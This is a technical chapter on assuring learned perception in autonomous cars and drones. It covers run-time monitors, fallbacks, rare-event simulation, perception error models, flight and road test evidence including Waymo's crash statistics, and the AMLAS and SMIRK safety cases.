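A run-time monitor is meant to flag when the detector is unreliable. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide this task among three guards, which cover the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. Monitors for learned perception mostly use the checks below.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | A frozen, blurred, overexposed or blocked camera | An object that the detector misses in a sharp image |
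| Unfamiliar input | Scenes unlike the training data, such as the first snow | Misses in scenes that look ordinary |
| Consistency between sensors | An object that only one sensor finds, or a sensor that has moved | Misses that the sensors share |
| Consistency over time | Objects that vanish, jump or keep changing class | An object that the detector never finds |

Image quality checks are the simplest run-time monitors, but they can flag harmless scenes as faults. Clear blue sky has no more recognisable shapes than fog, so a check for shapes could reject a traffic camera's best images.

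Comparing sensors is often more informative than checking each one alone. If a camera has turned by one degree, it places an object 100 metres away 1.7 metres too far to one side, and a steady offset from the position measured by radar reveals this. The comparison doesn't show which sensor is wrong, though, and both may be. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which temperature disturbed the calibration of both lidar and radar.

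Possenti and colleagues also released software that adds faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data. It has 94 fault types at four levels of severity and labels every affected image or scan. A team can use it to measure how many faults a monitor catches. The faults are synthetic, so the results may not carry over fully to real equipment.

Checking for consistent classification over time could have helped in Tempe, where the system kept reclassifying the woman. But detectors often reclassify distant objects, so a monitor that reacts to every change would trigger constantly.

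Recognising unfamiliar inputs is harder. One method is to train a second network to compress and rebuild the training images. The network rebuilds familiar images well, so a large difference between an image and its rebuilt copy suggests that the image is unfamiliar. SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system, uses this method. Other methods compare the object detector's internal values for a new image with those it produced for the training images. Both kinds of method work on the image itself, so they might flag snow even if nobody had listed it as an operating condition.

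Cima and colleagues consider it essential to check that inputs match the distribution used in development. But an image's familiarity does not always predict whether the detector will succeed. A monitor may flag an aircraft with unusual paint that the detector finds easily, and not flag an ordinary aircraft that the detector misses against forest.

The monitor may also fail on the same inputs as the object detector. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) tested a learned failure detector on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. When the failure detector triggered, the aircraft slowed down, which reduced failures by 42%. But yellow lines on one runway caused the steering network to make errors that the failure detector predicted poorly, because its training data had no such runway.

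### How a monitor's own errors add up

A monitor reduces risk only if the vehicle is safer after it triggers. In a hypothetical million encounters with obstacles, 2% occur in unfamiliar conditions. The detector misses one obstacle in 1,000 in ordinary conditions and one in ten in unfamiliar ones. Without a monitor, the detector misses 980 + 2,000 = 2,980 obstacles, and each miss leads to a failure.

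The monitor flags 90% of the unfamiliar encounters, and the vehicle then switches to a fallback, such as slowing down. The table shows total failures for different fallbacks and rates of false flags in ordinary conditions.

| Ordinary encounters flagged by mistake | Fallback fails in 0.1% of encounters | Fallback fails in 1% | Fallback fails in 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,198 | 1,448 | 2,560 |
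| 5% | 1,198 | 1,801 | 4,481 |
| 20% | 1,198 | 3,124 | 11,684 |

With a very safe fallback, the monitor prevents 60% of the failures, and false flags only cause delays. If the fallback fails in 5% of encounters, the same monitor makes the system more dangerous unless false flags are rare.

The middle entry, 1,801, is the sum of four kinds of failure. In ordinary conditions, the detector causes 931 failures, which the monitor can't prevent because nothing looks unusual, and false flags cause 490. The fallback fails in 180 of the correctly flagged encounters. The other 200 are misses in unfamiliar encounters that the monitor didn't flag.

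That last figure assumes that the monitor's errors are unrelated to the detector's. The monitor overlooks 2,000 unfamiliar encounters, and the detector misses obstacles in 2,000. The yellow lines suggest that these two groups could partly overlap. If they are the same encounters, the 200 becomes 2,000 and the total rises to 3,601, which is worse than with no monitor. A test of the monitor should measure how many of the detector's misses it catches, not just how many strange images it flags.

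False flags also accumulate quickly. A monitor that checks ten images per second and wrongly flags 1% of them raises 360 false flags an hour. Requiring several flags in a row before responding reduces false alarms, but the vehicle then depends on an unreliable detector for longer.

### Handing over to a simpler function

In run-time assurance, a monitor checks whether a complex function is about to break a safety limit. If it is, a switch hands control to a simple, fully verified recovery function. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft systems that contain complex functions, describes this architecture. The monitor, switch and recovery function need rigorous assurance, but the complex function may need less because the others limit what it can do.

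A run-time monitor works well when a few reliable measurements define the limit. Suppose a drone that can hover must stay inside a boundary. It flies at 20 metres per second, takes a second to respond and brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 20 metres before it responds and another 50 while braking, so the monitor triggers 70 metres from the boundary. Engineers can verify this calculation completely, whatever software is flying the drone.

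The same approach could catch a dangerous turn from a network that replaces a collision-avoidance table, if the intruder's position is known. It is much less useful for a missed detection, because the monitor needs another way to find the aircraft that the detector overlooked. For non-cooperative traffic, this usually means a second sensor with its own detection errors.

*SafetyNet* (2021) checks the path from a car's learned planner for predicted collisions and other faults, and substitutes a fallback path if necessary. In simulation, this reduced collisions by 95% but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. The collision check uses only the objects the car has detected, so it cannot predict a collision with a pedestrian the detector missed.

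Simple fallbacks also tend to intervene harshly. In simulated tests of *The Safety Shell* (2023), which chooses between several driving channels according to their predicted risk, a check based on safe distances had to brake at 8 m/s². The three-channel version rarely needed to brake that hard and kept the car moving more often.

The handover has to happen in time. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) uses the fault-tolerant time interval, the time the vehicle has to reach a safe state before a failure becomes critical. Suppose a car travels at 25 m/s toward an obstacle 100 m away. A fallback that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 39 m to stop, which leaves 2.4 seconds to recognise the failure and switch. Braking at 4 m/s² leaves only 0.9 seconds.

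The logic that switches between channels can also fail, and *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that research on algorithms usually gives this too little attention. If two channels fail together once in a million demands but the switching logic fails once in 100,000, the switching logic causes about 90% of the failures.

### Why an aircraft has fewer safe fallbacks

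A car that loses its object detector can usually slow down or pull onto the shoulder, and a train can brake. Stopping isn't always safe, but it takes a car seconds and a train perhaps a minute, and it reduces the energy of any collision. An aeroplane has to keep flying, so without its traffic detector it remains exposed to other aircraft until it lands.

Suppose a drone's monitor wrongly rejects the camera once an hour, and each time the drone flies without traffic detection for ten minutes. It is then unprotected for a sixth of the flight. If the system finds every intruder the rest of the time and avoidance leaves 15% of the original risk, the risk ratio is

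$$\frac{1}{6} + \frac{5}{6} \times 0.15 \approx 0.29$$

This barely meets ASTM's limit of 0.30 for non-cooperative traffic, even with a detector that never misses. One false alarm every ten hours would reduce the ratio to about 0.16.

A pilot on board makes the fallback much better. A monitor that alerts the crew when an advisory traffic detector stops working can lower the severity of the failure from hazardous to minor in the ratings from Cima and colleagues.

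An aircraft without a pilot can fall back by switching to another sensor, leaving the busy airspace or landing. A multirotor drone can also hover, although another aircraft may still hit it. Landing takes time and needs a clear site, which the aircraft may have to find with a camera. If low sun or a dirty lens has disabled the traffic camera, the same problem may disable the landing camera. The fallback therefore needs a source of information that still works in those conditions, such as radar or a stored map of surveyed landing sites.

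## Evidence from simulation, test campaigns and service

A collision-avoidance system can fail even after a team has tested the detector on images, the tracker on recorded detections and the decision logic on simulated tracks. Errors in one stage change the input to the next, and every manoeuvre changes the images that follow. Finding such failures requires testing the whole system, in simulation, in flight or on the road.

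### How stages that pass can fail together

Suppose two aircraft approach each other at the same altitude, and a camera system on one commands a climb. Once that aircraft has gained 200 feet, an intruder one kilometre away appears 3.5 degrees below the horizon, against the ground instead of the sky. At AirTrack's recall of 59% above the horizon and 36% below it, the chance of missing the intruder in all of any five consecutive images rises from about 1% to 11%, if misses are independent. A tracker that deletes a track after five misses may then lose the intruder. If so, the decision logic cancels the climb, and the aircraft returns to the intruder's altitude.

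Each stage could have passed its own test, and replaying a recorded flight would not expose the problem because the recorded images do not change in response to the system's commands. A closed-loop test would expose it because the climb changes the next image.

The result of such a test depends heavily on which encounters it includes. A system that handles head-on approaches well may do badly when the intruder turns at the last moment, so its collision rate in the test means little unless both occur in realistic proportions.

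### Encounters drawn from radar tracks

Aviation gets those proportions from an encounter model, a probabilistic model of how aircraft behave near each other. Katz and colleagues describe how engineers built the models used for ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The engineers searched the tracks for encounters, extracted variables such as altitude, speed and turn rate, and fitted a Bayesian network, which records how the probability of each variable depends on others. For example, aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, so the model draws an altitude first and then a speed likely at that altitude. A second network generates each time step from the one before until the encounter is complete.

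If both aircraft are in contact with air traffic control, the model has to generate their paths together, because a controller's instructions affect both. For aircraft flying by sight without a controller, it generates each path separately and combines them. Most non-cooperative traffic belongs to this second group. Researchers have built models for gliders, balloons and ultralights. Treating the paths as independent seems less reasonable near a small airport, where pilots follow the same circuit to the same runway. If there is too little data on a new type of aircraft, engineers have to rely on expert judgement.

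Engineers calculate the risk ratio from thousands or millions of these sampled encounters. Each encounter specifies where both aircraft are, but not the position of the sun, the haze or the ground behind the intruder. These all affect detection by a camera system, so engineers must add them in realistic combinations.

### Estimating collisions that almost never happen

Sampling encounters and counting failures is called Monte Carlo simulation. If the true probability of failure is $\mu$, the relative error after $N$ runs is about

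$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N\mu}}$$

Measuring a failure probability of one in a million to within 1% takes ten billion simulation runs. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making failures more common in the simulation and then correcting the estimate for the change.

Suppose a car hits a stopped vehicle only if its detector misses that vehicle in five particular images. The miss probability is 0.1 in each image, independently, so the collision probability is $0.1^5 = 10^{-5}$. Engineers raise the miss probability in the simulation to 0.7, and about 16.8% of runs now end in a collision. Each of these collisions is $(0.7/0.1)^5 = 16{,}807$ times as likely in the simulation as in reality, so it counts as only 1/16,807 of a collision. If 168 runs out of 1,000 end in a collision, the estimate is

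$$\frac{168}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{16{,}807} \approx 1.0 \times 10^{-5}$$

The relative error is about 7%. Ordinary simulation would need some 20 million runs to match it.

Raising the miss probability in the wrong images can ruin the estimate. Suppose the approach contains 100 images, of which the same five matter, and engineers raise the miss probability to 0.7 in all 100. The other 95 images have no effect on the collision, but they still enter the correction, and in a typical run they multiply the weight by about $10^{-43}$. The correct average depends on extremely rare runs with enormous weights, and a thousand runs will almost certainly include none of them. The estimate then comes out far too low, even though the runs seem to include most of the collisions needed to calculate it.

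In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) simulated a car following another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind, when the front car brakes suddenly. The rear car applies its emergency brakes if it detects an obstacle within 10 metres, and a gap of less than 2 metres counts as a crash.

| Sampling method | Runs used for the estimate | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
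|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed change to the detector | 100 | 77 | $2.6 \times 10^{-48}$ |
| Fixed change to the detector | 1,000 | 748 | $4.8 \times 10^{-44}$ |
| Adaptive | 100 | 52 | $5.0 \times 10^{-15}$ |

With 100 runs, the fixed method gave an estimate more than $10^{33}$ times lower than the adaptive method's. Its calculated standard error was 18% of its estimate, too small to reflect the difference.

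In each stage, the adaptive method simulates 100 runs, picks out those that came closest to a crash, and adjusts the miss probabilities to make such runs more common. After ten stages, it estimates the crash probability from a final 100 runs. The method clearly finds more plausible crashes, but the standard error is still about three quarters of the estimate, and the probability is too small to check by ordinary simulation.

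Adaptive stress testing looks for failures without estimating how often they occur. A reinforcement-learning program controls the uncertain parts of the encounter, such as the intruder's accelerations or the pilot's delay, and learns to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in a collision. It might find that the system fails when the intruder levels off just after an advisory. Engineers can then judge whether that is realistic and change the logic. The system may be safe if the search finds no failures, but the search may also have been too short to find them.

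### Replacing the detector with a model of its errors

Millions of closed-loop runs are practical when the decision logic takes a few numbers as input. A camera system needs a rendered image at every step, which Innes and Ramamoorthy say increases the computation about tenfold. Detectors may also respond differently to rendered images than to photographs.

A perception error model works without images. It takes the simulator's list of true object positions, removes some objects, shifts others and passes the decision stage a list with the same kinds of errors that the real detector makes. Piazzoni and colleagues proposed this in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using errors they had made up by hand.

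In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) then fitted the model to a real system. They ran the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on 1,000 recorded scenes from nuScenes and compared its output with the labels. They divided the car's surroundings into zones using 30-degree sectors and 10-metre rings, with four levels of visibility for each zone. For every combination of zone and visibility, they estimated the average position error and its spread. They also estimated the probability of detecting an object that the system had found at the previous step, and the probability of detecting one that it had missed.

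Using two detection probabilities lets misses cluster. Suppose the detector misses an object 2% of the time if it found the object in the previous image, and 80% of the time if it didn't. The average miss probability is 9%. The probability of five misses in a row is 3.7%, about 6,000 times what it would be if misses were independent.

Piazzoni and colleagues fitted one version for a front camera alone, one for lidar alone, and one for camera, lidar and radar together. They put each into a simulated car that Apollo drove, and ran each scenario 500 times. The table gives the share of runs in which the car came within a metre of the pedestrian or the other car.

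| Scenario | Front camera | Lidar | Camera, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps into the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| A slower car is ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera version detected the pedestrian about as often as the others. It failed because it estimated the pedestrian's position incorrectly, so the planner didn't predict a collision. A team that set a limit on missed detections but not on position error would have accepted this detector. The camera version did better in the combined scenario than with the pedestrian alone, because the slower car ahead made Apollo drive more slowly.

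Later work also uses these models to design the vehicle's control. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reduces perception errors to random jumps, measurement noise and bounded bias, which are simple enough to analyze mathematically. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) argues that ignoring such errors when designing the control can lead to unsafe driving.

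### What the error model leaves out

An error model can only reproduce the effects of factors that its builders recorded. Innes and Ramamoorthy fitted theirs to 37,498 labelled obstacles, using each obstacle's type, position, rotation and how much of it was hidden. Given one obstacle that the detector found and one that it missed, the model assigned the found one a higher detection probability about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weather, time of day and reflections, which the model omits, probably account for some of the remaining variation.

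Factors that the model omits matter most when they persist from one image to the next. The model treats misses in different images as independent, given the obstacle's recorded properties, so a long run of misses becomes almost impossible. This is partly why the estimated crash probability was as low as $5 \times 10^{-15}$. If glare hid the front car for the whole approach on one drive in 10,000, the true probability would be at least $10^{-4}$, some 20 billion times higher. More simulation with the same model would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

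Piazzoni and colleagues' model lets misses persist, but it averages over all the weather in the recordings. Separating the results by weather would require much more data. Out to 100 metres, the model's zones and visibility levels already make 480 combinations with seven numbers each, or 3,360 numbers in total. Four kinds of weather would raise the total to 13,440, and many combinations would have few examples or none. Piazzoni and colleagues fill such gaps by borrowing from neighbouring zones, which is sensible for adjacent patches of road, but borrowing from clear weather to fill gaps for fog would work poorly.

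Neither model produces false detections, so neither can be used to estimate how often the car would brake unnecessarily. Safety results from these simulations may therefore favour a detector with a very low confidence threshold.

Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid only if the vehicle behaves as it would with the real perception system. If the detector works on simulated images, a team can run the simulation with each and compare the vehicle's behaviour, but a model fitted to real recordings requires physical tests for this comparison. Checking that the modelled errors have the right size and distribution is easier, though Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge that it is probably less effective. That check would also miss errors caused by glare if the recordings contained no glare.

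### Flight tests as a check on simulation

The programme for ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X meant to replace TCAS on airliners, used flight tests mainly to correct its simulations. Katz and colleagues report that the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major campaigns. The flights helped validate and update the simulation tools and exposed several performance problems. They could not have proved that the system was safe, since even 279 encounters without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of about 1%. The test aircraft also had to stay safely apart, so they could not fly the most dangerous geometries.

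Airline pilots then flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months in ordinary, unscripted traffic. This operational evaluation tested whether pilots would find the alerts acceptable, which simulation can't determine. It led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracker.

ViSafe applied a similar sequence to cameras. Kapoor and colleagues built a digital copy of their test site and simulated three encounter geometries, each above and below the horizon, in ten weather and lighting conditions. They ran each of the 60 combinations 200 times and sent the rendered images to the same kind of computer the drone carries, so the tests included real processing delays. The table compares these runs with the corresponding flights.

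| Geometry | Closest distance without avoidance, simulated | Closest distance without avoidance, flown | Too close with ViSafe, simulated | Too close with ViSafe, flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 20 m | 41 m | 55% of 4,000 | 2 of 4 |
| Overtaking | 23 m | 44 m | 44% of 4,000 | 1 of 4 |
| Crossing | 49 m | 47 m | 52% of 4,000 | 1 of 4 |

The flight results only weakly support Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion that the simulation is a reliable and somewhat pessimistic guide to real performance. One failure in four flights is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from below 1% to about 80%. In two of the three geometries, the flights were also easier than the simulated encounters, because even without avoidance the real aircraft passed twice as far apart as the simulated ones.

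ViSafe left the drone too close to the intruder in 51% of 12,000 simulated runs. Without it, the drone would have been too close in every run, so the risk ratio is 0.51, against ASTM's limit of 0.30. The ratio and the limit aren't strictly comparable, because ASTM's standard concerns crewed aircraft and uses different distances. But the gap is large, and nearly all of it comes from intruders below the horizon.

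The fastest test, at a closing speed of 144 km/h, consisted of two flights with avoidance. Both kept a safe distance, which shows that the system can work at that speed. Two successes are weak evidence of how often it will work, however, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%.

ViSafe's avoidance logic also uses a control barrier function, which restricts the drone's commands to mathematically guarantee that the drone stays within a defined safe region. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee requires perception that is always accurate and never misses an intruder. The simulated failures below the horizon show that the guarantee offers little protection when the camera misses the other aircraft.

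### What flights near an airport revealed

Reliable Robotics, which operates a Cessna Caravan by remote control, tested a detect-and-avoid system for the US Federal Aviation Administration in August 2025. The aircraft flew 56 scripted encounters around Hollister airport in California. The system used ground radar and transponders instead of cameras, and fed their tracks to ACAS Xr, a version of ACAS X. The campaign is a good example of how a whole system can do worse than its parts, though it provides no evidence about learned detection.

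The remote pilot controlled the aircraft in 36 encounters and judged that 31 of them needed an alert. The system gave appropriate guidance in 21 of the 31 (67.7%). It gave no guidance in four, and the pilot rated the timing too late in eight. In one encounter, the guidance would have taken the aircraft toward terrain.

Earlier laboratory tests with simulated tracks had shown timely and appropriate guidance. In flight, most of the tracks came from transponder replies that did not indicate the intruder's direction, and their distance errors were thousands of feet. The company suspects that these tracks caused much of the poor performance. The manufacturer had also not implemented the rules that govern flight near an airport for tracks of this type. The laboratory tests did not reveal this omission because they used only ADS-B and radar tracks.

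Other parts of the chain had problems too. The radio link delivered 91.6% of the radar messages on average, below the 98.2% the company had calculated it needed. The radar never detected a small drone about six nautical miles away, even when the drone carried a reflector that should have made it look as large as a Cessna 172.

AVweb reported in April 2026 that the company considered a key result to be further validation of how ACAS X changes its behaviour near airports. That is hard to reconcile with the final report, in which the company wrote that the device did not follow the airport rules. The final report is the better evidence, and its frankness makes it useful to other developers. Its percentages also have limits, because the encounters were designed to provoke conflicts, the equipment was a prototype, and the ratings were a pilot's judgement.

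A team with a learned detector could easily repeat the laboratory mistake by testing its decision logic only on clean tracks. The tests should include tracks from the real detector, with their gaps, delays and drifting positions.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

Road vehicles can gather far more experience than test aircraft. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher.

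Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's standard. At the national fatality rate, about three people would die over that distance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

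Injuries are much more common, so the evidence about them is much stronger. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected at the human rate, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Waymo also had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, roughly 3 instead of the expected 58.

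The main uncertainty is the crash rate for human drivers, who don't report every crash to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported and adjusts their rate accordingly. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, supports the result. IIHS examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police.

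One objection to these comparisons is that driverless taxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But empty taxis cannot explain why Waymo had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, which is probably the figure most relevant to detection. Speed may explain more. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% for human drivers. The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so the result doesn't show that Waymo beats an attentive driver.

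The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* also provides some evidence about phantom braking. It found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars. If Waymo's cars often braked unnecessarily, other drivers should run into them more often. Unnecessary braking may still happen, but it does not seem to cause many crashes on city streets.

This evidence applies only to the conditions in which it was recorded. Waymo's analysis excludes freeways and covers surface streets in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, where snow is rare or absent. In November 2026, *Fortune* reported that California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the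 second time that year. *Carscoops* reported two safety recalls by the end of the month, one still without a fix.

Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in its crash rates. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that aggregate safety figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases. The injury reduction is real and important. But the cars in a driverless fleet share software, so if it misunderstands a situation, the same error can recur in thousands of cars. An average over past miles gives little warning of such errors.

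### When the software changes

Waymo accumulated its 271 million miles over several years, with successive versions of its software. The record supports the claim that Waymo's development process has produced safe software so far, but it does not measure the safety of the version now on the road on its own.

The worst crashes are too rare to measure separately for each software version before it is replaced. Waymo added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. At that pace, a release used across the fleet for six weeks would cover about 23 million miles. Based on past crash rates, Waymo would expect about 15 injury crashes over that distance, so a doubling would probably be noticeable. It would expect only 0.25 crashes with serious injuries or deaths. If the release made these five times as frequent, there would still be a 28% chance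 of seeing none.

TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a message every time they tell a pilot to manoeuvre. These advisories are far more common than collisions, which makes them useful warning signs. Katz and colleagues describe how regulators and researchers collect the messages to find weaknesses. A learned detector makes this harder, because an intruder it never finds produces no advisory and therefore no message. To count those misses, an operator would have to compare the detector's output with an independent record of traffic, such as ground radar.

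A more basic gap in the road data is that US companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Outsiders can therefore calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. The IIHS researchers also had to read the crash descriptions to decide which incidents a human driver would have reported, and they consider this unsustainable as fleets grow.

### Driving models without a list of objects

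All the perception tests described so far need a list of detected objects, which an end-to-end driving model may not produce. Such a model is a single network, or several networks trained together, that turns camera images into a planned path or steering commands. Tesla and the British company Wayve both develop such systems. Training the whole system to drive well can avoid losing information between stages, but it removes the points where engineers measure errors.

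If a network does not output separate detections, engineers cannot compare a miss probability with a limit or apply a confirmation rule to a series of detections. They also cannot use a perception error model, which needs an object list to modify. If the car fails to stop for a pedestrian, they may be unable to tell whether the network overlooked the person, misjudged the distance or planned badly.

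Some end-to-end models output boxes as well as a path. One is SparseDrive, which Liao and colleagues retrained to give more weight to dangerous errors. The boxes are useful for finding faults, but a correct box doesn't prove that the planned path takes the object into account. The network could mark a pedestrian and still drive on, or it could stop for one it hadn't marked.

A better test is to render the same approach to a crossing twice, with and without a pedestrian, and compare the planned paths. If the path with the pedestrian doesn't change in time for the vehicle to stop, the network has failed, regardless of the boxes it draws. Repeating this for many pedestrians, distances and lighting conditions gives a failure rate that engineers can compare with a requirement. But the test needs realistic images at every step, so it brings back the rendering work and the doubts about realism that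 perception error models were meant to avoid.

Developers can also add a separate detector that checks the planned path for obstacles, as long as its misses don't coincide too often with the main network's failures.

Crash records work as well for end-to-end models as for any other design, because they cover the whole vehicle. But they become available only after the software is in use, and a new version may be replaced before the records show whether it causes more serious crashes, as with the six-week release.

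## Safety cases, standards and approval

Regulators usually have to decide whether to allow a system before it has a crash record. Developers must therefore make a safety case, an argument from requirements, data and tests that the system will be safe enough. Several standards now cover safety cases for machine-learning components, but the most important ones in aviation are still drafts.

### The six stages of AMLAS

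Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS to build the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. Each of the six AMLAS stages ends with a partial argument, which developers write by filling in a template. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a network that finds stop signs for a self-driving car.

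| Stage | What developers must deliver | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | A description of the vehicle, its surroundings and the component's role, with safety requirements for the component | Detect a sign within 80 m in 95% of images, report a nonexistent sign in under 1%, and place signs within 1.2 m |
| Requirements | Performance and robustness limits that a test of the network can measure, and a check that they match the safety requirements | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 at every listed level of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage |
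| Data | Data requirements and their justification, separate sets for development, internal testing and verification, and a log of how the team made them | British signs only, each entirely inside its box, in every feasible combination of conditions |
| Learning | The trained model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | The candidate with the best balance between misses and false detections |
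| Verification | Results on data that played no part in development | Extra images of hard cases, such as half-hidden signs in fog and low light |
| Deployment | Assumptions about hardware and conditions, integration tests and a monitoring plan | Repeat the tests after converting the network to lower-precision weights |

The translation into network metrics is the weakest part of the example. Suppose all the test signs are within 80 metres. A detector that finds 90% of them and makes no false detections has an average precision of 0.90, so it passes, yet it misses 10% of the signs, twice as many as the safety requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues do say developers must show that the chosen threshold satisfies all three safety requirements. Separate limits on misses, false detections and position errors would make this much easier to show.

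The limit on false detections also depends on the rest of the car. At ten images per second, a false detection rate of 1% per image means the detector reports a nonexistent stop sign every ten seconds on average. This is acceptable only if later software requires several detections before the car stops, so the safety case has to cover that requirement too.

The data stage is demanding even for stop signs. The listed conditions have three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations, though some can't occur. The example uses German images, so the team has to remove signs that aren't used on British roads. The team also adds synthetic images because heavy rain is too rare. To balance the numbers, it merges several uncommon wildlife warnings into one class, but this provides no more evidence about any one of those signs.

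If verification reveals a failure in fog, the team returns to the requirements and the data, then trains again. Researchers have also used AMLAS for a wildfire alert system and for software that recommends sepsis treatment, so it isn't specific to vehicles. But AMLAS lists what to deliver, not how much is enough. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that how to set precise metrics and justify the data are still open questions.

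### SMIRK, a complete public example

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues took SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator, through all six stages of AMLAS. They published its software, its data and all 34 documents that AMLAS requires, which makes the work unusually easy to check.

The SMIRK safety case covers a very narrow operational design domain (ODD), chosen so that the case could be completed. SMIRK operates on a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, walking or running in a straight line at constant speed.

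A radar detects objects and calculates the time to collision. If this falls below four seconds, which is about 78 metres at top speed, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to a small YOLOv5 detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a few simple rules reject impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. SMIRK brakes only if the detection passes every check.

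Each added check can prevent false braking but can also cause the system to miss a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as a more severe hazard than unnecessary emergency braking, but easier to control, because the driver can still brake after a miss but has no chance to counteract the unnecessary braking. They set requirements to limit both hazards. A driverless car would have nobody to brake after a miss.

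Engineers from a company that had not developed the model led the verification, using 208,884 new images. The table shows the main results.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
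| Groups of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% in the test results | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| Position error | At most 50 cm | 12.8 cm at worst | Not reported separately |

(The first two rows slightly understate both detections and misses, because the totals include images without a pedestrian.)

The detector alone raised too many false detections, so SMIRK needs the anomaly detector to meet its requirements. But with the anomaly detector, 2.3% of groups of five images contained at least two misses. The test results use a limit of 3%, and Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK passes, but it fails the written requirement, which sets the limit at 1%.

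The results by subgroup reveal a more serious problem.

| Pedestrians in the verification images | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Male road worker | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Anyone partly outside the picture | 16% | 22% |

More than 90% of the missed images of the child were from beyond 80 metres, which is outside the required range. The misses of the road worker are more worrying. The object detector found him almost every time, but the anomaly detector then rejected about 2,500 of those detections, probably because the people in the training images all wore casual or business clothes. In total, the anomaly detector caused 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres, and 92% of them were of the road worker. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it also keeps treating that object as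 an anomaly, so a single wrong rejection can prevent braking for the rest of the approach.

The published results label this group "males", but the only adult man in the verification images is the road worker, so the label hides the cause. The log of known weaknesses lists children and partly visible pedestrians but not road workers.

Borg and colleagues also tested the complete system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations of settings so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. In 13 further encounters with cones, spheres and other shapes, SMIRK never braked. Only four of the 25 pedestrian encounters used the road worker, too few to expose the problem with the anomaly detector.

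### Lessons from SMIRK, and its limits

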